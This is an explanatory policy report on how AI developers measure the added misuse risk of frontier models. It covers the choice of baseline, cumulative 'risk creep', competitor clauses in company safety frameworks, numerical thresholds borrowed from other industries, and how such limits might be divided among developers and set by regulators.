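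Measuring risk against a baseline helps less when the developer needs to know the amount of harm. A laboratory trial can show how many times more often novices succeed with AI than without it, even if nobody knows how many attackers there are. To turn that ratio into deaths or dollars, the developer still needs the number of attempts and the damage from each success, which are among the hardest inputs to estimate.

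A limit on added risk needs to state the amount of added harm, because the same percentage can mean very different amounts. If heart attacks kill 9 million people a year and sharks kill 10 people, a 5% rise means 450,000 more deaths a year from heart attacks but only one more every two years from sharks. A small percentage can also add more harm than a large one. An assistant that doubled a risk of $2 million a year would add $2 million, while one that raised annual cybercrime losses of $500 billion by 0.1% would add $500 million. A percentage limit also allows larger increases as harm grows. If ten releases each raise the risk by 5% over the one before, they raise it by 63% in total.

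### Four baselines for one assistant

Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers make 10 attempts a year by some route, each success causes $1 billion in damage, and the threshold T is $100 million a year. A company wants to release an assistant with which 5.4% of attempts would succeed, so the expected harm is $540 million a year. Suppose also, to keep the comparison simple, that none of the AI models has working safeguards.

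| What attackers would otherwise use | Success rate | Yearly harm | Added by the new assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet without AI | 1% | $100m | $440m |
| The best AI available in 2023 | 1.5% | $150m | $390m |
| The company's previous model | 4.5% | $450m | $90m |
| The best competing model | 5% | $500m | $40m |

The assistant exceeds T on the first two baselines and passes on the others.

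A comparison with no AI shows how much AI has added to the risk. Researchers can make this comparison by giving one group of novices only the internet, as Hong and colleagues did. But it is a poor measure of the effect of one company's decision, because an attacker refused by that company's model will probably try another model before giving up on AI.

A fixed date gives everyone a stable reference, but Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* objects that it ignores changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. The strength of this objection depends on what the developer holds fixed. Suppose political unrest has doubled the number of attempts since 2023. If the developer compares against the world as it was in 2023, it will attribute to the assistant harm that the extra attackers would have caused with the old tools. In the example, five of the ten yearly attempts would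 be new, and that harm would be $75 million a year. If the developer instead compares against today's world with the AI of 2023, that harm is not counted.

A company can easily compare a new model with its predecessor by running the same tests on both, as the UK AI Security Institute did in 2024 with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such a comparison shows what the upgrade changed, which may be little even if both models are dangerous.

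A competitor's model is often an attacker's most realistic alternative. Koessler and colleagues note that if the baseline includes current AI, companies must still decide whether to count their own models or only those of their competitors. They also ask whether to count models that competitors are expected to release. If companies count these, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

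Some evaluators compare models with people instead. This can show whether a model could replace a human expert, which is useful for a capability threshold. But most attackers have no expert to help them, so the comparison does not show how much the model adds to what they could already do.

### The baselines in company policies

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 review of developers' safety policies by Alaga and Chen, draws its main distinction between two kinds of baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline excludes modern AI, for instance by allowing only the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used, and recommended that developers make this clear.

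The Forum's mid-2025 survey of its six members found differences in the baselines they used. Anthropic compared the danger of a model without safeguards to a fixed 2023 baseline, but could take competitors into account when deciding which safeguards to require. Microsoft compared its models with currently available tools, including open-weight models. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that people could not achieve with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models.

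Amazon looked for "material" help beyond publicly available research or existing tools, and gave internet search as an example. "Existing tools" may also include other AI models. For the assistant in the table, the added risk would be $440 million if the baseline excludes other models and $40 million if it includes them, so an outsider could not tell whether the assistant complied with a $100 million limit.

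### How small additions accumulate

Suppose a company's threshold allows each new model to add up to $100 million a year in expected harm over the previous one. If the company releases ten models in succession and each adds $90 million, every release passes, but expected harm ends up $900 million a year higher than before the first release.

If H₀ is the yearly harm before the first release and H₁ to H₁₀ are the levels after each one, the intermediate levels cancel when the company adds up its ten results:

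(H₁ − H₀) + (H₂ − H₁) + … + (H₁₀ − H₉) = H₁₀ − H₀ = $900m

A limit on each step therefore allows the total to reach ten times T after ten releases, and there is no limit on the number of releases. If the baseline were fixed at H₀, the second model would already add $180 million, and the company would have to strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back.

A company can also stay under the limit by taking smaller steps. If its next model would add $180 million, it can release a weaker version that adds $90 million, then a few months later release the full model, which adds another $90 million. Similarly, five companies that each release two models, and compare each one with the latest model on the market, can together add $900 million without any of them exceeding the limit.

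The Forum calls this "risk creep". Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can let total risk rise undetected and create a false sense of safety. Better defences might offset some of the increase, but a company that measures only the latest step would not know whether they had.

A developer could add a limit on the rise in any one year. A yearly limit of $100 million would block a second $90 million release in the same year, but one such release a year would still add $900 million in ten years. To limit the total, someone has to keep a fixed reference point. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open-weight models periodically review whether cumulative trends call for a different threshold. Alaga and Chen want developers to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. No developer can do that alone if much of the risk comes from other companies'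 models. (A fixed baseline for each company does not solve this either, unless the companies also divide up the total.)

### Relaxing safeguards when a competitor's are weaker

Besides using competitors' models as a baseline, several companies have reserved the right to weaken their own safeguards in response to those models. Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed this only in consultation with governments and only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

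From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards on much weaker grounds than before. It could do so if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, press the American government to act, and keep more conservative safeguards than the other developer.

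OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows an adjustment only if the company rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

The last condition prevents an endless decline in safeguards. If every company followed it, none could relax its safeguards below those of the least careful developer, but that developer would still determine how far the others could relax theirs.

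The example shows the reasoning behind such clauses. If safeguards stopped everyone from misusing the new assistant and all the attackers switched to the best competing model, annual harm would fall by only $40 million, from $540 million to $500 million. That is a small part of the $440 million that the assistant adds compared with no AI. The safeguards might also cost a great deal and refuse many legitimate users.

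Companies may also worry about losing customers to less careful competitors, although Williams and colleagues found no framework that gave this reason. They also mention commercial reasons to stay strict, since customers may trust a safer company more and it will be better prepared for regulation.

### How the reasoning can fail

A company that wants to use such a clause must show that the competitor's model is dangerous, that the model's safeguards are weaker than the company's, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would make little difference. Williams and colleagues expect mistakes at each step.

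Companies can find it hard to measure the abilities of their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Measuring a competitor's model is harder, because a company may have to rely on published test results that are incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. If it overestimates the competitor's model, it may relax its own safeguards in response to a danger that model does not pose.

Safeguards are even harder to compare from outside. A competitor may keep some of them secret, and others may not be visible in the model's answers. Two companies may get equally good protection from different methods. Commercial pressure could encourage a company to underestimate the competitor's safeguards and overestimate its own. Joint testing would help, and some companies have already tested each other's models.

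Even with perfect information about the competitor, the total risk stays the same only if, among other conditions, attackers know that the other model can help them. In the example, suppose half of them have never heard of it and would use the internet alone if the company's well-known assistant refused to help. The yearly harm is then $300 million with the assistant's safeguards and $540 million without them, so removing the safeguards adds $240 million instead of $40 million. The added harm exceeds the $100 million limit if more than 15% of attackers would fail to find the alternative.

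Attackers also have to be able to switch models easily. Williams and colleagues think they usually can, but running an open-weight model may require powerful hardware and technical skill that a user of a hosted assistant does not have.

They think the condition least likely to hold is that two models together are no more useful than one. Suppose the competitor's model is better at planning and the company's assistant is better at solving practical problems. If an attacker who used both had a 7% chance of success, the yearly harm would be $700 million, and removing the assistant's safeguards would add $200 million. Testing each model on its own would not reveal this added harm. The clause is even harder to justify for accidents such as bad medical advice, because the harm grows with the number of people who use a poorly protected model, whatever else is available.

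Williams and colleagues warn that such clauses could erode safety standards even if every company measured the added risk correctly. One careless developer could prompt the others to relax their safeguards all at once, or a series of small changes could raise the risk gradually. They cannot imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They find a closer precedent in biological research, where one more laboratory working with a widely studied virus may seem to add little risk. But those laboratories, unlike AI companies, are under strict regulatory oversight.

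A company that introduced a safeguard and later removed it could also increase its legal liability, because it could hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

### The clauses in late 2026

Anthropic's 2024 clause is no longer in force in its old form. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the required safeguards that the clause would have allowed Anthropic to lower. The July 2026 version still has an appendix entitled "Commitments Related to Competitors". But Anthropic now promises to maintain its protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do, giving up the freedom to lower them that it reserved in 2024.

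In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter calls the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The old policy contained an exception for competitors' conduct, but outsiders could reasonably have read it as unconditional.

OpenAI was still using the framework that contains its clause when it assessed Astra in August 2026. Later that month, the company decided to rewrite the framework, and it is unclear whether the clause will remain.

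Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that the company's adoption of the safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company dropped this provision in September 2025, but may still lower its security against theft if comparable public models are less secure. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the September version also formally allows the company to justify a deployment on the grounds that it increases risk only slightly compared with competitors. SaferAI's researchers therefore lowered the company's score for defining a risk tolerance.

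The wording from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also dates from 2025, and little evidence shows how the companies apply it. The EU's code of practice appears to let developers compare their security against theft with that of open-weight models, but Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the same applies to safeguards against misuse.

### Help that is already freely available

The argument for counting added risk from what is already available is strongest when anyone can get the help for free. If an attacker can download a model that answers every question, a hosted assistant that refuses the same questions prevents nothing. Its refusals do turn away students and defenders, who may be less willing than an attacker to look for a model without safeguards. If the baseline were fixed at 2023, every later developer would have to keep refusing these questions, however widely available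 the help had become. The Forum therefore considers a fixed standard unsustainable unless the whole industry adopts it.

Tse and colleagues apply this reasoning to open-weight releases. They think a model adds very little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. They would reserve the most intensive testing for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed models, and use lighter checks for those well below that level.

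The fair baseline for a model's added risk is the help that attackers can already obtain, which may be less than existing closed models are capable of giving. If a hosted model can guide a novice through building a weapon but its safeguards stop almost everyone who asks, an equally capable open-weight model could add nearly all of that help to what attackers can get. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

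An open-weight release changes the baseline for every other developer, and nobody can withdraw it. If a careless developer publishes a dangerous model, similar models released later add less risk. The later developers may be right that their releases change little, but the first developer cannot make that argument, because its release created the danger.

### When nobody's contribution seems to count

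Some critics object that counting only added risk excuses a total risk that nobody should accept. They compare AI developers to a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. They argue that nobody would excuse that laboratory just because another was equally careless.

If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the second laboratory adds almost another full percentage point of risk, and a limit on added risk would count all of it, so the comparison does not show that added risk is the wrong measure. The critics' objection is much stronger when one source of harm can replace another. Suppose five companies offer identical models without safeguards, and attackers with access to at least one of them cause $540 million in harm a year, compared with $100 million without AI. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would use another and the harm would stay the same.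 Each company could therefore correctly report that its model adds no harm, even though the five models together add $440 million a year.

This problem is most acute in Meta's framework, where a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Two equally dangerous models could each fall below the threshold because the other exists.

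Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the worker's disease. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator responsible for failing to protect the worker.

A single company needs to know what its own decision would change, and the answer may be close to nothing. But a government that could require all five companies to add safeguards would prevent up to $440 million in damage a year, so it should measure added risk against a world without any of their models. The government can't see the combined risk if companies publish only the risk they add relative to one another. Anthropic's risk reports are meant to help with this. According to thezvi, Anthropic should be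 candid in them about the overall risk, even where its own models add little to it.

### The European transport rule

European transport regulators have a rule that also takes the existing situation as its baseline. Under this rule, called GAMAB from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so T is in effect zero. If AI developers had to follow it, the first of the ten $90 million releases would fail. The total could not rise, and each improvement in safety would become the standard for the next system.

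The rule suits transport partly because a new railway system often replaces an old one. A new AI model usually joins those already available, and attackers can choose whichever helps them most. A model could be safer than every existing one and still add risk, for example if attackers combined it with another.

The "state of the art" suggests good current practice as the reference, whereas the competitor clauses use a developer with weak safeguards. The Forum suggests that companies could commit to safety standards at least as strict as those of the current ecosystem and share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. This would resemble the transport rule if companies had to match the better-protected models, but it would allow much the same decline as the competitor clauses if they only had to match the worst-protected ones.

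A related principle, "globally at least equivalent", allows a new risk if the operator reduces risk elsewhere by at least as much. For example, an AI company's model might add $90 million a year in damage from hacking, while giving defenders early access to it prevents $100 million. The company would have to estimate both figures accurately enough to compare them, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often contain no method for combining different risks.

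## Where the threshold should be set

After deciding what T covers and which baseline to use, a developer has to choose the number. Koessler and colleagues found three main methods that regulators in other industries used to choose their thresholds. Most regulators seem to have copied a limit from another industry or country, some looked at the risks people already accept, and a few weighed costs against benefits.

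### Risks people already accept

In theory, people's behaviour shows how much risk they will put up with. British safety regulators looked at common activities such as driving when they considered how much risk from nuclear power stations was tolerable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared nuclear power with coal, the competing way to generate electricity.

This method assumes that people know roughly how large a risk is, that they could avoid it, and that they get something in return. Drivers more or less meet these conditions, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack do not.

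The fact that a society runs a risk is also weak evidence that its members accept it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) mentions an estimate by Gryphon Scientific that accidental releases from laboratories could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years and kill up to 80 million people. At the highest death toll, that is between about 6,000 and 143,000 expected deaths a year. Most people have never heard of the estimate, and experts have strongly disputed it, so nobody can say that the public has agreed to such a risk. The estimate would therefore be a poor basis for an AI developer to argue that society should tolerate a few hundred more deaths from misuse.

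A regulator could ask whether coal or nuclear plants were the more dangerous way to produce electricity, but an AI assistant has no comparable alternative. For biological misuse, the nearest equivalent is perhaps a university course in microbiology, which also gives useful knowledge to a few people who might abuse it. However, a university teaches a limited number of students over several years, while an assistant can help millions of people at once.

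### Limits copied from other industries

A regulator that copies an existing limit assumes that the limit was set well and still makes sense in a new setting. The best-known limits are very strict. American aviation allows at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. For a member of the public near a British nuclear plant, the yearly risk of death must stay below 1 in 10,000 and is broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many other regulators use 1 in a million a year as their limit for an individual.

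These figures give strange results when applied to AI. If each of the 700 million weekly users of the leading AI systems used them for an hour a week, the total would be about 36 billion hours a year, and a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would allow 36 catastrophes a year. The limit for individuals has a similar problem. A risk of 1 in a million for each person living next to a nuclear plant adds up to very few deaths, because few people live there. But an epidemic could reach nearly everyone, and the same risk for each of 8 billion people adds up to 8,000 expected deaths a year.

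Regulators usually set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. These limits might suit AI misuse better, but they vary far more. The table shows some of the limits that Koessler and colleagues report for an accident with 1,000 deaths. The British and Swiss figures come from a 2020 survey by Sandia National Laboratories. The last column is the probability multiplied by 1,000.

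| Limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people | Probability per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| British transport of dangerous substances: unacceptable | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| British transport of dangerous substances: acceptable | 1 in a million | 0.001 |
| Dutch nuclear industry: limit | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels: unacceptable | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 |
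| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels: acceptable | 1 in 100 billion | 0.00000001 |

The British limit accepts an average of one death in 1,000 years and the Swiss limit one in 100 million years, a difference of a factor of 100,000. Some of the gap may come from what each limit covers, since a rule for transport can apply to many journeys and a rule for installations to a single site. Even so, a developer that wanted to copy a limit from other industries could choose from a very wide range.

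The Dutch limit also becomes stricter as accidents get larger, with the permitted probability falling by a factor of 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths. At 100,000 deaths it is 1 in 10 trillion a year. In the 2025 expert survey described earlier, the median estimate of the chance that people would cause an epidemic of that size in 2028 was 0.3%, which is 30 billion times as high. An AI model responsible for a tiny part of that risk could still exceed the Dutch limit.

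No developer could show that it meets limits like these. Suppose again that 20 groups a year attempt a biological attack, that 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds without AI, and that each success kills 10,000 people. Under the acceptable British level for 1,000 deaths, an assistant could raise the chance of success by at most 1 in 20 million per attempt, or 0.05% of the rate without AI. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could not reliably detect even a doubling. A developer that adopted the limit would have to withhold almost any model that can discuss biology, or claim compliance without evidence.

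Experts from the AI, nuclear and aviation industries discussed such comparisons at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. According to the OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, some pointed out that frontier AI is new, changes constantly, has little record of incidents and serves many purposes. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a fair reply on novelty, because a regulator can set a limit before it has a long record of accidents. But AI developers cannot test how many people will want to start an epidemic next year in the way that nuclear engineers could test how often valves and pumps fail.

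### Costs and benefits

A regulator can also work out the threshold directly by comparing an activity's benefits to society with its harms. In principle, it would raise T until any further increase would add more harm than benefit. Koessler and colleagues found that few regulators had done this systematically, but they think AI may need it because its benefits may exceed those of any other industry.

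Shipping is the main exception they found. Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit an activity must bring to outweigh the risk of one death. They took the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and used company revenue to measure the benefits.

If airlines earned $5 billion for each expected death, a shipping business that earns $1 billion a year would be allowed to cause 0.2 expected deaths a year, and an AI company that earns $50 billion would be allowed to cause 10. But revenue is a poor measure of what AI is worth to society. Koessler and colleagues note that it may leave out fundamental scientific advances. A developer that gave away a useful open-weight model would earn no revenue from it and so get no allowance for harm. A company could also increase its allowance by raising its prices. The method also assumes that the level of risk in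 aviation is acceptable for an activity whose victims may not be its customers.

To measure benefits properly, a regulator would have to make value judgments, such as what a human life is worth and how much weight to give future generations. If it valued a life at $10 million, a limit of 50 deaths a year would be justified only if systems at the limit brought more than $500 million a year in benefits. If it valued a life at $1 million, the benefits would only have to exceed $50 million a year.

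Ziosi and colleagues are more sceptical of cost-benefit analysis. They consider it poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty because it handles public goods and hard-to-quantify harms poorly. One alternative they list is "robust decision making", which is used in planning for climate and disaster risks. Planners test each option against many possible futures instead of looking for the best option under one forecast.

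For example, a regulator might compare limits of 5, 50 and 500 expected deaths a year. If developers' estimates turn out to be ten times too low, a limit of 500 could allow 5,000 deaths. If the estimates are ten times too high, a limit of 5 could block medical tools that would add only one death every two years. A limit of 50 might avoid the worst result in both scenarios, even if it is best in neither. The regulator would still have to decide which scenarios to consider, but would not have to know which one will occur. Ziosi and colleagues say that such techniques remain largely untested for frontier AI.

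### The levels proposed for AI

Very few people have proposed a numerical risk threshold for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 workshop paper, describes existing thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capability. The table compares five of the numbers that researchers have suggested, most of which they offered as examples.

| Subject | Level | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
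| Critical infrastructure | At most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables an actor to damage it | Risk, with no fixed severity |
| Cyberattacks | Less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage | Risk |
| Events with 1,000 or more deaths | Less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year | Risk |
| Success of an attempted weapons attack | A rise of 25 percentage points | Mostly capability |
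| Accuracy or completeness of an attack plan | A rise of 25 percentage points | Capability |

The figures for infrastructure and cyberattacks come from Campos and colleagues, and the one for events with 1,000 deaths comes from Buhl and colleagues. If an attack on infrastructure killed 1,000 people, a 10% yearly chance of it would mean 100 expected deaths a year. That is 100,000 times the acceptable British level for transport, and a million times the level in Buhl and colleagues' example. Campos and colleagues use the 10% only to show what a limit might look like. They also say that a developer must justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis, and a 10% limit would be a very large departure.

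The figures for weapons come from Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. A model crosses their general threshold, which is qualitative, if it is "substantially more useful" for planning or carrying out an attack than sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. In a case study, they suggest several ways to measure this. By these measures, a model poses an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it raises the attacker's chance of success or the quality of the plan by at least 25 percentage points. It also poses an intolerable risk if it takes a novice halfway to the level of a human expert and the gain is at least 10 points.

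Researchers could measure these gains in exercises like the one Meta ran before it released Llama 3. Teams wrote fictitious plans for an attack, some with the model and some with only the internet, and experts scored the plans. Raman and colleagues place their threshold at a "substantial" effect to leave some margin before a "severe" one. They also argue that some thresholds should ignore a model's safeguards, because users can get around them.

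An increase of 25 percentage points can add a huge amount of risk, although Raman and colleagues mean to be cautious. If a model raised the success rate of whole attacks by that much, 20 attempts a year would lead to five more successes and, at 10,000 deaths each, 50,000 more deaths a year. The effect is much smaller if the increase applies to only one stage of an attack. Suppose an attack has five stages, each of which succeeds 10% of the time. A model that raises one stage's success rate to 35% increases the whole attack's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 3.5 in 100,000, which adds only five deaths a year.

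The same threshold can therefore correspond to 5 or 50,000 expected deaths, depending on how the stages combine and how many people try. Raman and colleagues chose this kind of measure because they doubt that anyone can reliably estimate the likelihood of rare catastrophes. A developer can test a model against this threshold much more easily than against T, but cannot tell from the result whether the expected harm is acceptable.

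### Arguments for a stricter limit

Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety when the harm is severe and irreversible. A developer that sets T too low loses some sales and delays some benefits but can raise it next year, whereas if it sets T too high, people may die before it learns of the mistake. Delay can also cause permanent harm, for example if people die because a blocked model would have helped to find a medicine sooner. The argument for strictness is therefore strongest where a single release could lead to a very large loss and where researchers could get most of the benefits another way, such as through access for vetted laboratories.

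Uncertain estimates are another reason for caution, but expected harm already includes the possibility that things turn out worse than the best guess. If a developer gives proper weight to the bad cases, lowering T just because it is unsure would count the same uncertainty twice. A lower T makes sense if the developer suspects that its estimates are biased downwards, or if it particularly wants to avoid the worst outcomes.

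The risk estimate can also be made cautious. Clymer and colleagues ask for conservative inputs, which in the worked example raised the estimate of added risk from $40 million to $160 million a year. Suppose a regulator thinks a risk of $200 million is acceptable but halves the limit to $100 million because estimates are unreliable. The assistant would then fail, although the best guess of its added risk is a fifth of what the regulator considers acceptable. To avoid applying caution twice, the regulator should decide whether the margin belongs in T or in the estimate, and tell the developer.

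Raman and colleagues show that a model can pass or fail depending on whether the developer compares the threshold with the average estimate of the model's effect or with the upper end of the confidence interval. On the rough figures from the laboratory trial, an assistant would pass a limit of $100 million a year if judged by the average ($26 million) but fail if judged by the upper end ($108 million). Raman and colleagues would have the developer collect more data in such a case, which seems sensible.

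A limit may also need to be stricter when the people at risk gain nothing. Regulators sometimes set stricter limits for people who need special protection. American oil and gas facilities, for example, have to meet them for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. But people who have never used an AI system may still benefit from a vaccine it helped to design or from software it made safer. This is a reason to count such benefits when setting T, but not to count benefits that go only to the company and its customers.

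### Arguments for a looser limit

A strict limit can prevent a great deal of good. Koessler and colleagues would set a higher threshold where the benefits are large. But Raman and colleagues write that "intolerable risks are absolute" and that no benefit can justify failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid them. They would let regulators weigh benefits only against lesser risks.

This disagreement is partly about whether "risk" refers to an attack or to the chance of one. It is easy to agree that no benefit could justify an attack that kills a million people, but every useful model carries some chance of contributing to one. Raman and colleagues accept some chance too, since a model that helps attackers by 20 percentage points stays under the limit on their main measure. If a limit allows any probability above zero, somebody has to decide how much, and it is hard to see how they could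 do that without considering what society gets in return.

The cost of safeguards might also be a reason to set T higher. If a developer could meet the limit only by checking every user in person, the limit might close down a service that helps millions of people. But a limit that rises with the cost of safeguards gives developers a reason to exaggerate that cost and less incentive to find cheaper safeguards. Koessler and colleagues count this incentive among the advantages of risk thresholds. Many industries keep the upper limit fixed and consider cost only below it.

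False alarms are perhaps the most practical objection. Suppose 5 out of 100 assistants are truly above T, and an assessment is wrong one time in ten. On average, it will block 4.5 of the dangerous assistants and 9.5 of the safe ones, so about two-thirds of the blocked assistants would be safe. Developers who see this will probably lose respect for the limit.

How bad this is depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. If releasing a dangerous assistant does 20 times as much damage as blocking a safe one, the 4.5 correct decisions prevent as much damage as 90 needless blocks would cause, and only 9.5 needless blocks occur. A false alarm also does less damage if it leads to more tests before a final decision.

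Raman and colleagues point out another disadvantage of a very strict limit. If any detectable effect counts as intolerable, a developer is better off with tests that detect nothing. They want evaluators to look for small effects and treat them as a warning, while the threshold itself stays higher. For the same reason, a T that no developer could meet might leave society with less information about the risk than a somewhat looser one.

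### Dividing a limit among developers

Campos and colleagues define a risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. A developer's threshold covers only its own systems, so someone has to divide the total among developers. Otherwise, each developer may use up all of it. If ten developers each had an independent 10% yearly chance of enabling damage to critical infrastructure, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 65%.

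The obvious solution is to give each company an equal share of the acceptable risk. If society will accept 100 added deaths a year and there are five companies, each may add 20. The total stays within the limit if the companies' risks are separate and add up, which would be roughly true if each attacker used one company's model and gave up when it refused.

However, an attacker refused by one company can try another. Suppose an unprotected model would add 200 deaths a year if every attacker had its help, and a fifth of the attackers, accounting for 40 of those deaths, start with each of five companies. If a company's safeguards stop half of the attackers who start there, it reports 20 deaths and meets its share of the limit. But if those who are refused try the other four companies, and each company has an independent one-in-two chance of stopping them, only about 3% of attackers will fail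 everywhere. The total is then about 194 deaths a year, nearly twice the limit, although each company's report looks correct.

To keep the total at 100, every company would have to stop about 87% of the attackers who try its model. That figure depends on how often the companies' safeguards fail together. If all five companies used the same classifier, and any jailbreak that worked on one model worked on the others, attackers would gain little from switching models, and each company would only need to stop half of the attackers. The total could be higher if attackers combined models with different strengths.

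One careless company can undo the effect of the others' safeguards. If four companies stop 87% of attackers and the fifth stops none, all the attackers end up using the fifth company's model, and the total is 200 deaths a year. The other four cannot prevent this by being stricter. Where attackers can easily switch models, a regulator would do better to work out from the acceptable total how strong every company's safeguards must be than to give each company its own limit on deaths.

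Dividing the allowance among companies also raises questions of fairness. Equal shares would give a small company with a few thousand customers the same allowance as one with hundreds of millions, and a company could get a second share by splitting in two. Shares based on the number of users would favour the largest companies and make it hard for new companies to start. If a sixth company entered the market under equal shares, each company's allowance would fall from 20 deaths to about 17, which might put an existing product over its limit. Ziosi and colleagues list the build-up of risk across developers as an open problem, and none of the proposed numerical thresholds for AI comes with a rule for dividing it.

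### Who should decide

Companies know the most about their models and how people use them, but they profit from a release while outsiders suffer much of the harm. A company's usual ways of thinking about risk may not help. Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard technique called risk-bearing capacity, which measures how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. A company could survive an attack that killed thousands of strangers, so this technique could lead it to accept far too much risk.

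Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set limits on harm to society. Regulators also have information that companies lack, such as intelligence about how many people want to carry out an attack and how vulnerable their targets are. Campos and colleagues agree that regulators should set these limits through democratic processes, but until that happens, they want developers to set and publish their own after consulting the public and any regulator that can advise them.

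For now, the EU's code of practice largely lets companies set their own thresholds. This approach is quick to introduce, and companies can revise their thresholds as models change. But two companies could set very different thresholds for the same danger, as British and Swiss regulators did.

A national regulator answers to its own citizens, but an attack can harm people in any country. The country where a company is based gets jobs and taxes from its success, so it may accept more risk than other countries would. Raman and colleagues point out that a rich country could recover from infrastructure damage that might be a catastrophe for a poorer one. They want governments, companies, researchers and affected communities to take part in setting the thresholds.

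Raman and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ran a larger exercise between August and October 2024. In it, 166 experts said how far they agreed with 98 statements, and members of the public could answer a separate consultation. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports support for having several groups of stakeholders set thresholds together, but no agreement on how they should do it.

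The OECD's consultation was open to everyone, but probably appealed most to people who already knew the subject. On its *AI Futures* page, the OECD first asked which publications on risk thresholds respondents had found useful, and then how appropriate they considered thresholds based on computing power. Someone with no background in AI could hardly answer either question, but may still have firm views on how many deaths would be unacceptable.

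It would be better to ask the public about values and experts about estimates. Few people can say whether the right probability is 1 in a million or 1 in 100 million, but many could say whether an attack that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 separate deaths, or whether a new medicine would justify some added danger to people who never use it. A regulator could turn such answers into a numerical threshold and publish its reasoning. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did something similar in the early 1980s, when it consulted the public on its safety goals.

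The governments that agreed in Seoul to work on shared thresholds planned to define them before the Paris summit in February 2025. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still described the available definitions as largely qualitative.
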